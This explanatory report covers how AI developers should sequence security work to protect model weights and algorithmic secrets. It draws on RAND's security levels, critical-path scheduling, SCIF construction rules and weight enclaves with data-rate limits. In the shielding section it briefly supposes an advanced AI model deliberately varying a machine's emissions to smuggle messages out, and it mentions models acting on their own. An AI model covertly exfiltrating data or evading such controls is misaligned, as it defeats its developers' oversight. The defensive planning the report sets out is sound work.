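# Which security work AI developers must start first: ordering slow and fast upgrades

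## Background: what is protected, against whom, and how a critical path is found

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold assets that a foreign intelligence service might want to steal or sabotage. Protecting those assets against a state takes many separate tasks, which can take anywhere from an afternoon, for withdrawing a contractor's access, to years, for a hardened building with government accreditation. A developer with limited staff has to decide which tasks to start now because others depend on them, and which can wait without harm.

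Deciding which security work to start first requires knowing what the assets are and who is after them. It also relies on the critical path method, a standard project management technique that engineers at DuPont and Remington Rand developed in the late 1950s.

### Model weights and algorithmic secrets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored as very large files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, put the weights of the largest models of the time in the terabyte range. The security levels described below come from the same report.

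Whoever copies the files immediately gets most of the model's value. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and a thief avoids that cost. According to RAND, the thief would need only two other things, computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, which is the structure into which the numbers fit. The computing power would cost an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the files. Safety training offers little protection after a theft. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and once worked on security at Anthropic, described in Ladish (2024), *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, how his group removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 model for a few hundred dollars.

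The defender does have some advantages in protecting model weights. Copying terabytes is slow and fairly easy to notice. Hardly anyone needs to read the whole file, since most work with a model goes through an interface that returns answers without exposing the weights.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished techniques and know-how that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to train and run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls them algorithmic insights and groups them by the stage at which they help. Some apply to training itself, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training, or make the finished model faster and cheaper to run. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

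A secret of this kind rarely exists in only one place. A training recipe may exist at once in code on a developer's machine, an internal design document, a chat channel and the memories of the people who wrote it. Recipes range from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how hard it is to steal. Participants in their expert workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through a chat at a party.

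A thief who steals a secret still needs chips, data and engineers to turn it into a working model. But the secret improves every model the thief trains afterwards, and such improvements add up. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months.

Where each asset is kept matters a good deal for scheduling. A developer can put the weights on a few servers and focus on protecting those. Know-how is found wherever researchers work and talk, so protecting it means changing the daily work of a large part of the company. The two assets also overlap, because someone who obtains the weights can sometimes work out the techniques behind them.

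### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

RAND's 2024 team interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior security staff from AI companies, and sorted attackers into five operational capacity (OC) classes by the resources they can put into a single operation. The resources below are RAND's rough upper bounds, and the examples come partly from Ladish's talk.

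| Class | Resources for one operation | A concrete attacker | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days, $1,000 | A hobbyist trying a ready-made attack kit on company after company | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | A ransomware operator looking for any firm with an unpatched server | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | Lapsus$, the group that broke into Nvidia in 2022 | SL3 |
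| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state infrastructure and legal cover | A state hacking unit for which the company is number 400 on the list | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | A leading state pursuing a prize such as the F-35 fighter | SL5 |

Attackers in the middle of the table, such as Lapsus$, need little sophistication. By Ladish's account, its members were not far from being a group of teenagers. They tricked employees into letting them in, moved through the network, and left with source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords. They needed no unknown software flaws. The F-35 theft probably belongs at the top of the table, judging by what was stolen. Ladish attributes it to China and says the attackers first entered the less secure companies among the aircraft's many contractors, then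 worked inwards.

OC3 also covers insiders, who have little money but a lot of access. RAND grouped them with the other attackers in OC3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) recalled one such insider, a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design.

Each security level is defined by the attacks it can stop. A system at SL1 can likely stop OC1 attacks, a system at SL2 can likely stop most OC2 attacks, and so on up to SL4. The definition of SL5 is weaker, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

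RAND's benchmark for each level describes the minimum measures a system at that level would have, including those of every lower level. SL1 consists largely of basic security practices, such as using multifactor authentication and a reputable cloud provider. At SL2, the developer keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and restricts staff to interfaces that make copying the weights difficult. SL4 moves critical protections into hardware, including a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At SL5, weights not in production use are kept on a network with no outside connection, behind eight independent layers of security. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a later attempt to turn that level into requirements.

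These benchmarks deserve more trust at the lower levels. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed almost completely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 therefore rests on informed opinion, and nobody has the field data to confirm or refute it.

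For algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same five attackers and added a parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5. To reach a given ISL, a developer must meet the corresponding SL for weights and then add measures to protect secrets. The two levels need not match. A company that thinks attackers are more likely to target its weights than its secrets could reasonably aim for SL4 on weights and ISL2 on secrets.

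### Where developers stood

There is little public evidence about how secure AI developers are, and the best-known estimates are guesses by people close to the industry. In February 2024, Ladish made what he called an informed guess that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3.

In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart similarly estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people that wants US developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. Her estimate is one person's judgement, and she noted that no company states its level publicly. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. This is somewhat at odds with her estimate, because a company that allows it has not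 finished SL2 under RAND's benchmark.

In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures of the lower levels. This is consistent with Thiergart's estimate but does not make it more precise. The two guesses from 2024 and 2025 do not show a trend, because different people made them using different information. If they are roughly right, the typical developer in mid-2025 was about two levels below what RAND thinks is needed against a top-priority state operation.

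RAND usually advises developers to finish one security level properly before investing in the next, because costs rise steeply. But it advises a developer that must climb several levels within a few years to identify the higher-level measures it cannot complete quickly and start them alongside the easier work. These measures differ between developers, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expressly declined to rank the measures within each level.

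### Finding the critical path

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, publishes a guide to scheduling large projects. GAO's *Ten Best Practices* define the critical path as the longest path through the sequence of activities. Its length sets the earliest date the project can finish. Float is how long a task can slip before it delays that date.

To find both, a planner lists every task, its duration and the tasks that must finish before it can begin. The planner then works forwards to find each task's earliest start and the project's finishing date. A task with no predecessor can start at time zero, and any other task can start once the last of its predecessors has finished. Next, the planner works backwards from the finishing date to find each task's latest start. Each task must finish before the first of its successors has to begin, and its latest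 start is that deadline minus its duration. A task's float is its latest start minus its earliest start. In a simple plan, the tasks with no float make up the critical path.

Suppose a developer wants a shielded room for its model weights, with a device on the network connection that limits how much data can leave. The device is a standard product, so the developer can order it before anyone has designed the room.

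| Task | Must follow | Duration (months) | Earliest start | Latest start | Float (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Write the room's specification | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Build the room | A | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C. Order and receive the device | – | 8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| D. Install and test | B and C | 2 | 13 | 13 | 0 |

The room is ready at month 13 and the device could arrive at month 8. Installation needs both, so it starts at month 13 and the project ends at month 15. The device takes eight months to arrive, so the developer can order it as late as month 5 and still have it by month 13.

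Each week of delay in the specification delays the finish by a week, even though the specification is only a month of meetings and paperwork that a busy team might put off. The device takes eight times as long, but the developer could wait five months to order it without changing the end date. If the order goes out at month 5 and the supplier delivers a month late, the project ends at month 16, so a planner who distrusts the supplier's estimate will order sooner.

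The critical path can also change. If the developer pays for faster construction and cuts the build from twelve months to six, the room is ready at month 7, but the device still cannot arrive before month 8. The project then ends at month 10, only five months earlier than before. The device could previously have arrived months late without delaying the project, but now any delay in its arrival pushes back the finish. For this reason GAO's *Critical Path Management* recommends recalculating the path after every update, and suggests watching tasks that are close to critical, such as those with five days of float or less. It also recommends moving people from tasks that can safely slip to tasks that cannot.

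The calculation is only as reliable as the links in the plan. If a manager adds a requirement that the device be on site by month 8 just to fit a quarterly schedule, its float drops to zero on paper, even though no other task requires it before month 13. GAO's *Common Barriers to a Valid Critical Path* warns that artificial dates and missing links can make tasks look critical when they are not.

### Duration, importance, cost and exposure

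People who argue about what to do first often have different things in mind: the longest job, the most important protection, the biggest item in the budget, or a vulnerability they are currently worried about. None of these is the same as being on the critical path.

Importance is perhaps the easiest property to confuse with being on the critical path. In the shielded-room example, the device may well be the most important protection, since it stops terabytes of data from leaving, yet it has five months of float. The specification protects nothing by itself. GAO's *Best Practices Checklist* rules out a critical path made up of activities that managers have assumed are important. The planner has to derive the path from the detailed schedule. Importance determines whether a task belongs in the plan and what the developer loses by leaving it out.

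A task's cost can also be a poor guide to how long it takes. In one GAO example, two painters work for two eight-hour days, so the job lasts two days but takes 32 hours of labour. Waiting is the extreme case, because it takes time but almost no labour. In another GAO example, a couple building a house expect to wait 20 days for a construction permit, and they use the time to choose a plumber and an electrician, work that has more than 20 days of float. Security projects involve many such waits, for permits, suppliers and background checks, and spending more at the end can't always make up the lost time. A manager who ranks tasks by cost will tend to overlook these waits.

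The critical path method finds the earliest date on which all the work can be finished, but it doesn't account for exposure, meaning what a thief could steal before then. For example, deleting the copies of weights on researchers' laptops that Thiergart mentioned might take a week. In a plan that ends at month 15, and with no other task depending on it, that job has more than fourteen months of float, so a planner who looked only at float could leave it until the end. That would be a bad mistake, because the copies could be stolen on any day of the delay. A developer should delete them this week, while someone else works on the specification.

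## Set the target and the date, and separate readiness from activation

The critical path gives the earliest date a protection can be working. Whether that is soon enough depends on when the developer will need the protection, which is a judgement about the asset and the attacker. For example, a developer might decide that SL3 is enough for its current models, but that a model able to do AI research on its own will need SL5 from its first day because leading states will make stealing it a priority.

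### Counting back from a need-by date

The need-by date is when the asset or the threat will require a protection to be working. The latest safe start date is the need-by date minus the lead time.

Suppose a developer needs the shielded room from the earlier example, which takes 15 months from specification to final test, by 1 March 2028. It must start by 1 December 2026, so starting on 1 November 2026 leaves one month to spare for the whole project. If the developer expects to need the room a year sooner, on 1 March 2027, it should have started by 1 December 2025. Starting on 1 November 2026 would then deliver the room 11 months late, a shortfall schedulers call negative float.

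A developer with negative float can look for a faster method, accept weaker protection for a while, or postpone whatever needs protecting. The developer partly controls the need-by date because it can delay a model, but it can't control when an attacker acts.

### Where the date comes from

One source is a developer's own safety framework, which sets capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. One is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity, and build working attacks on them, in many well-defended real-world critical systems without human help. The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

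A threshold ties protection to the capability that makes it necessary, but it may give very little notice, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It had run the evaluations over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model met the threshold, making it the first the company had placed at that level. OpenAI released Astra two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

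The 25 days partly reflect how much evidence OpenAI wanted before it made the designation. Planners could also have taken a warning from February, when OpenAI first treated a model as High, the level below Critical. That would have given them about seven months' notice, which is still less than half the time the shielded room takes.

Astra did not necessarily need SL5 on 1 September. The threshold measures what a model can do to other people's systems, and OpenAI's response dealt mostly with misuse and with unauthorised actions by the model, although it also strengthened protection of the weights. But Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step", and an intelligence service would plainly want such a model.

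OpenAI also moved its own need-by date by delaying parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. The delay was bearable because the work took weeks. Waiting for a building would mean a pause of a year or more, which a company with several competitors would find much harder to accept.

The other source is a forecast, which gives more notice but may be wrong. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is mainly intended for a developer close to fully automating its AI research, so the relevant forecasts are those for automated researchers. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams "as soon as early 2027".

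OpenAI's date is a goal the company is trying to reach, while Anthropic's is the earliest date it thinks possible. A developer that plans for its median estimate has about an even chance of not being ready in time. That is a reason to plan for an early date, at least for tasks that cost little to start.

### How long the highest level takes

The SL5 Task Force built version 0.1 of its Standard, a preliminary draft from March 2026, around lead times. Lisa Thiergart wrote it with Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and someone credited only as Guy. The task force was then a year old and had about 100 people on its technical side, including security engineers from leading AI developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a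 note that being listed does not imply endorsement. Their help with the draft therefore does not commit their companies to following it.

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. It takes controls from the catalogue and adds what SL5 would demand beyond them. It covers only requirements that a developer must plan years ahead, such as constructing facilities, procuring hardware and building the organisation's own capabilities. The task force left the many other necessary controls to later versions. It wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029 and argues that developers can't add the slow items at short notice.

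Surprisingly for a document about lead times, the draft gives no duration in months for any long-lead item. For example, it mentions that hardware security features "require years to develop", but not how many. A planner can take a list of tasks and some of the links between them from the draft, but must get the durations from builders and suppliers. The draft also has no schedule showing that 2028 or 2029 is achievable.

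The best-known time estimate comes from press coverage of RAND's 2024 report. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, based partly on an interview with report co-authors Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, said the necessary measures "could take five years to implement". Its examples were hardware that decrypts weights only inside a protected chip, and completely isolated networks for training and research. RAND (2024) itself called for investments "starting today".

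Five years from mid-2024 is mid-2029, towards the end of the task force's horizon. But a developer that started when the Standard appeared, in March 2026, and needed the full five years would finish in March 2031. The task force's dates leave that developer 33 months, to the end of 2028, or 45 months, to the end of 2029. Either the work can go considerably faster than RAND expected, or developers had to start well before the draft came out.

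Nevo returned to the question in 2025 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal published by the American think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress). He wrote that if national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the United States would "still be years away from being able to do so". He proposed a coordinated federal effort over the next two to three years, led by the White House National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It would cover hardware, software, personnel and facilities, along with shared services such as government teams that attack the systems to test them. Nevo did not promise that a full-scale facility, which he thought would cost tens of billions of dollars, would be finished in that time.

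These estimates are less independent than they look, because Nevo was the first-named author of the RAND report and the task force took its definition of SL5 from that report. All of them put the work in years, which is probably right, but the exact number rests on expert judgement. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the task force's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, says that on the default path AI is likely to reach the thresholds for automated research before anyone reaches SL5. A developer could use five years as its pessimistic case, then replace that figure for each item with the time a supplier quotes.

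### Readiness and activation

If the slow work takes years and the warning may last only weeks, a developer can't wait for the warning before it starts. But it also doesn't want to work under SL5 rules for years before it has to. The task force therefore separates readiness from activation. Readiness means having in place everything the developer can't obtain quickly, and activation means switching to the stricter way of working. The task force wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, while its host's page gives the aim as three to six months.

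Applied to some of the main measures in the Standard, the division might look like this:

| Area | Readiness | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Finish, shield and inspect the room | Move the weights into it |
| Network | Install and test an isolated network beside the current one | Cut the outside connections |
| Staff | Vet and train the people who will handle the weights | Admit only those people unescorted, and never one alone |
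| Research | Rehearse typical work in a mock environment | Move all work that touches the weights |

Readiness mostly takes money and security staff's time, while activation slows researchers every day. Nevo argued on these grounds that building the option does not in itself slow AI progress. That is broadly right, although engineers who build a mock environment have less time for other work. Readiness also needs upkeep. For instance, vetted employees leave, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would have developers rescreen the most trusted employees every 13 months.

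A schedule worked backward from the need-by date must include the time activation takes. If the need-by date is 1 March 2028 and activation takes six months, the developer must be ready, and must have decided to activate, by 1 September 2027. The room takes 15 months, so work on it had to start by 1 June 2026. A developer that starts on 1 November 2026 will have the room in February 2028, a month before the need-by date, but will not finish activation until August, five months after it.

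Six months is also about seven times as long as the time between OpenAI's first announcement about Astra and Astra's designation. So even a developer that met the task force's aim would have to start switching before a model reached the threshold, for example when one reached the level below, or hold the model back while it switched. The draft does not break the six months down into tasks, so the aim has no public schedule yet.

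### Starting cheaply, and the risk of waste

Developers can do much of the slow preparation before they commit to the expensive part. Suppose the 12 months for building the shielded room are split into four months for drawings and permits and eight for construction. A developer can write the specification, commission the drawings and get the permits within five months, then stop. If it later decides to go ahead, the room will be ten months away instead of 15. The device that limits outgoing data takes eight months to arrive, so the developer would have to order it on the day construction begins.

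Other early steps also cost little compared with construction. A developer can pay for an option on a suitable site, which stops someone else from taking it. It can require security features in its contracts for AI chips, as the Standard recommends, along with a test of sample chips before it accepts delivery. It can also build a small mock-up of the secure environment to find out what breaks. Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with leading developers, according to her profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

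Some of this spending may still be wasted, because the capability that justified it may arrive later than forecast or the technology may change. In the draft, the task force has not settled how much shielding equipment racks need or whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand a state attacker, and it says that new evidence may change its requirements. A developer that buys racks to the strictest specification today could find that a later version requires less.

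A rough calculation with invented figures shows why this objection is stronger against construction than against preparation. Suppose the drawings and permits cost $2 million, the rest of the room costs $38 million, and there is a one-in-four chance that the developer will need the room as designed. The early spending on drawings and permits is wasted only if the developer doesn't need that room, so the expected waste is three-quarters of $2 million, or $1.5 million. In return, the developer has a one-in-four chance of getting the room five months sooner, which avoids 1.25 months of exposure on average. Preparing early is therefore worthwhile if a month of exposure costs more than $1.2 million.

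Building immediately as well would put another $28.5 million at risk, on average, to save a further 2.5 months. That is worthwhile only if a month of exposure costs more than $11.4 million. For a model that cost $78 million to train, as GPT-4 reportedly did, a 2 per cent monthly chance of losing it is an expected loss of about $1.6 million a month. On these numbers, the developer should pay for the drawings now and wait before building.

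The result depends heavily on whose losses count. Nevo points out that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft or a planted backdoor, and that a company investing heavily on its own falls behind its rivals. If the public's losses were included, the building might easily pass the test too. Nevo therefore argues for government involvement, but his plan still proceeds in stages. It starts with a feasibility study, which includes checking which existing facilities could be converted. Small pilot sites follow, able to run models but not to train them from scratch. These sites could also serve as emergency shelter for a model that turns out to be critical only after training. Full-scale construction begins after the pilots succeed.

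Staging works less well for secure chips, because a developer that misses the design phase can't make up for it later by spending more. It also doesn't help much when engineers are scarce, since the ones preparing for SL5 are often the ones who could be fixing today's weaknesses.

### What developers have promised by a date

Anthropic has had to make that trade in public because its Responsible Scaling Policy has required it since February 2026 to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with concrete plans. Readers can compare the targets with the results using the current roadmap and *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of completed and altered goals.

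| Security goal | First target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Select and begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done; two under way by 2 April |
| List what an isolated research environment needs, with a first analysis of costs and timelines | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Prototype a check that outputs come from a specific set of weights | 30 September 2026 | Achieved, by Anthropic's account |
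| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; widened in October to cover data centres and platforms |

The second row is the most relevant to long-lead work. In May, Anthropic postponed the study of isolated environments by four and a half months so that the staff could work on the general hardening programme in the last row, which it thought would do more for safety. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had run workloads in prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The company may have changed its mind because of a prototype that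 took fairly few resources, at least about running models, which is a smaller undertaking than isolating the whole research network.

However, Anthropic reported that it did not focus on physical security, which it had originally planned to simulate as well. It says it explored the systems with the longest lead times, but its public update gives no durations or costs, so outsiders still can't use the work to check a schedule. The company also grades itself and removes details that could help attackers from the public version.

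The hardening programme is not due until July 2027, months after the earliest point at which Anthropic thinks its systems might automate research. Anthropic expects to have met "most of the goals" by then, but this one is not on its list of what it will have finished. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the roadmap's items are public goals and not commitments. Anthropic reserves the right to change them, but promises to try not to weaken a goal merely because it failed to meet it. The postponement in May was at least public, and Anthropic gave a reason and a new date.

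Other developers have tied security promises to capabilities. Nevo reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned to reach SL2 for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI's framework included no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. A promise to reach a given level once a model crosses a threshold does not set a date for starting the work, so a developer could make the promise in good faith and still start too late.

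## Start the buildings, isolated networks and secure hardware

Physical work suffers most from a late start because many of its steps depend on earlier ones. A builder can't put up a shielded wall until someone has chosen the site and decided which spies the wall must stop, and no one should install the servers until the room has passed inspection. The building's network and chips also involve delays, some of them outside the developer's control.

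### What the building rules require

US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material in ICD 705 facilities, or Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs). These range from a room the size of a shipping container to a whole building, according to Area Development's trade-press guide *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*. ICD 705 is a May 2010 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. Builders work from its companion document, ODNI's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020).

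The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* applies some of these rules to every room with a network path to protected weights or secrets. That covers the data centre and any office where researchers log in, so a developer with headquarters in San Francisco may need hardened rooms there too.

The walls, floor and ceiling of such a room must form one continuous enclosure, and every duct, pipe and cable that passes through must leave it intact. The rules ban windows unless a safety code requires one, in which case it must not open and must be shielded against radio and light. People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from following an authorised colleague in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones stay outside, and all equipment inside uses wired connections.

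The TEMPEST rules cover signals that leak from equipment. Computers give off faint radio waves, and their power use varies slightly as they work. A spy with the right instruments can sometimes tell from this what they are processing. Builders therefore put radio shielding around the room and add equipment that smooths the power supply.

The Standard also calls for separate shielding on the racks that process protected weights. This shielding must weaken signals by 100 decibels at all frequencies from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, which lets out only one ten-billionth of their power. It provides a second layer in case the room's shielding fails, and it can also separate systems within the room. Another reason for it is that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary a machine's emissions to send messages out, a concern that would not arise in an ordinary government building.

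A developer worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys needs to follow a different subset of ICD 705 from one that also fears sabotage, theft of algorithmic secrets or a model acting on its own. The task force does not list which rules belong to which subset, so the developer's security staff have to work that out before an architect can start drawing. This is the one-month specification from the earlier example, and everything else has to wait for it.

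In 2025 ODNI was updating the directive for the first time since 2010, and Area Development expected the new version to require more TEMPEST and radio protection. The US Navy had already made radio-frequency countermeasures mandatory in all its new ICD 705 facilities through a January 2023 directive, which is listed in slides by NAVFAC (2024), its facilities engineering command. The SL5 Standard still cites the 2010 directive and the 2020 specifications, and its drafters think AI data centres may need an updated version with extra rules of their own. A developer designing a room now should probably assume that the shielding requirements will get stricter.

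Defence contractors had until the end of 2025 to plan for the new directive, and generally have four to five years after that to comply. That is a long time for companies that already own such facilities. It also means an AI developer starting now will probably have to compete with them for specialist builders.

### From the site to the inspection

The alarm rules make the choice of site a security decision. Guards must respond within five minutes where sensitive material is accessible in the room, and within 15 minutes where it is locked in approved containers. Weights loaded on running servers seem closer to accessible material than to locked material, so a remote site with cheap electricity may need its own guards. The site also needs space for outer layers, such as fences and controlled areas, which should detect intruders before they reach the protected room.

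A developer can examine several sites before buying one. ODNI's *SCIF Pre-Construction Checklist* is a 20-page form that gives the accrediting official enough information to set the minimum requirements. Project staff can mark anything they don't yet know as unknown, and the form itself is unclassified. A private developer may have no government official to send it to, but its own security chief can use it to compare sites, which takes some staff time.

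Design comes next. According to Dahms and Cartagena, writing for the Society of American Military Engineers, an accrediting official and a TEMPEST specialist weigh the threats against the cost. They can take account of protection that the surroundings already provide, and can add measures above the minimum where the risk justifies them. Their decisions determine how much space the facility and its support systems need, so a late change can affect the whole floor plan.

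Even small decisions can hold up the drawings. For example, the architect can't specify the walls until someone decides whether the room will be used for amplified sound, such as speakerphones or video calls. Adamo Security, a company that builds these facilities, advises clients that the minimum soundproofing rating is 50 on the standard scale with amplified sound and 45 without it. The SL5 Standard bans video conferencing in protected rooms, which may make the decision easier.

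The developer also has to decide on shielding before construction begins. The Standard calls for TEMPEST measures to be included in the original construction as far as practicable, because a contractor who later cuts a hole for a cooling pipe can undo the shielding. Protection is harder to add to a finished building. Mondaq's *Leasing SCIF Space*, a legal guide to the new directive, advises landlords to find out whether existing facilities can have their walls and internal structure altered as needed or must be completely rebuilt.

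*Concept to Clearance* (2026), a training session by the same society of military engineers (SAME), covers contract award, construction supervision, accreditation and occupancy, in that order. Accreditation comes near the end, but a builder who waits until then to call the inspector takes a risk, because a shield is hard to check behind a finished wall. Bryan Construction, another specialist builder, recommends involving inspectors as early as possible.

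Unlike a defence contractor, an AI developer doesn't have to wait for a government official to accredit its facility, because the Standard lets the developer's own chief security officer or site manager do it. However, the task force has not settled whether a company's approval of its own building provides meaningful assurance. A developer could reduce this problem by hiring outside inspectors and having them photograph the shielding before the walls are closed. If it later needs government accreditation, it would already have evidence that it could otherwise get only by taking the walls apart.

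### How long a facility takes and what it costs

Most published durations come from builders marketing their services. Bryan Construction advertises that it can take a client through planning permission, design and construction in "as little as 4-6 months", which leaves out accreditation. Adamo Security includes bidding, government approval, permits, construction, accreditation and moving in, and says that in its experience even the smallest project rarely takes less than six months. Both estimates are lower limits rather than typical durations, and both companies are used to government work.

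Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that construction, accreditation and any coordination with the government can take years for the isolated, hardened facilities at the highest level of protection. This is compatible with the builders' figures because these facilities are much larger projects. Within a year, a developer could plausibly have one hardened room big enough to store weights or give a few researchers access, but a facility for training its next model would take far longer. The 15 months in the earlier example is a reasonable working assumption for a room, but not for a large data centre.

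Area Development puts the average cost of ICD 705 facilities at $350 to $1,000 per square foot, so a 10,000-square-foot room would cost between $3.5 million and $10 million. A million square feet at the top rate would cost $1 billion, or 5 per cent of a $20 billion data centre. Nevo expected a full-scale SL5 facility to cost tens of billions. This comparison is rough, because the published rate is an average for all kinds of ICD 705 facilities and probably doesn't cover shielded racks or the heavy cooling and power lines that pass through a data centre's walls. Still, it suggests that for a very large project, the cost of the hardened shell matters less than the time it adds.

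The shell is also cheapest when it is part of the original plan. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that drew on 21 experts, concluded that building security in from the start is simpler, more cost-effective and sometimes the only way to get it. Data-centre operators are now building at an unprecedented rate, so the developer may lose the chance to do this cheaply even if the threat is still years away.

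Waiting for an official standard for AI data centres would be a mistake. The US standards agency NIST published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), in July 2026, but it covers only the computing environment. NIST left the building, the site perimeter, the supply chain and the staff to a related initiative. The existing ICD 705 rules are imperfect for a building full of AI chips, but a developer can give them to an architect today.

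### The isolated network and the weight enclave

The task force describes a network with two parts, one inside the other. The outer part has no connection to the internet or to the company's ordinary systems, and researchers use it for experiments and much of their daily work. The inner part consists of the weight enclaves. Training, fine-tuning, running a protected model and studying its internal workings all need direct access to the weights, so they take place in an enclave.

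Only approved and cryptographically signed code can run in the enclave. Each program has to pass testing before someone signs it, and researchers can't open an interactive session there to try something out. If a protected model designs an experiment and writes the code for it, that code runs in a confined environment on the outer network, away from the weights.

The enclave's main defence against theft is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, which works even if every alarm fails. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, and the developer wants copying them to take a year, even if a thief uses the entire allowance. The limit would then be about 32 kilobytes a second. A token is roughly four bytes of text, so the enclave could send out about 8,000 tokens a second, enough for 160 AI researchers each producing 50 tokens a second.

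A thief might also compress the weights. If a copy a quarter of the size still works well enough, the thief needs only three months to steal it, and the developer has to cut the limit to 8 kilobytes a second to restore the full year. That leaves enough capacity for 40 AI researchers, so a company hoping to run thousands would soon reach the limit.

The task force suggests ways to send less data out of the enclave. The developer can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or remove a model's intermediate reasoning and send out only its answers. The protected model could also send out a brief plan, which a less capable model on the outer network would turn into code. Each option changes how research works, so the developer should try them in software before deciding how large the enclave has to be. The approach also assumes that the weights are much bigger than the useful output,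 so the limit would give very little protection to a small model that produces a lot of text.

The limit must cover every line out of the enclave. Data centres usually have a separate management network, which administrators use to restart or repair servers remotely, and IAPS warns that a thief could send weights out through it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends isolating this network and hardening access to the small controllers that manage each server. Architects can easily plan for this on a network diagram, but if they forget a management line, the expensive limiting device on the main connection would be almost useless.

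### Why the software is slow work too

Much of the work of building an isolated network is replacing tools that rely on an internet connection. A programmer normally downloads outside code libraries as needed, asks a cloud-based assistant for help and tests a change within minutes. On the isolated network, the AI developer must keep its own copies of the libraries, run its own assistants and screen everything that comes in. For the enclave, it must also build automatic tests, a signing service and debugging tools that help researchers find faults without letting them browse the weights.

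If testing and signing each change takes an hour, a researcher who used to try twenty small changes in a day can try at most eight. The developer can recover some of that lost work by batching changes or by testing them first on an unprotected model outside the enclave, but it has to try these methods to learn which ones work. The prototypes Anthropic ran in 2026 to measure lost productivity are the right kind of first step because they provide data from real work.

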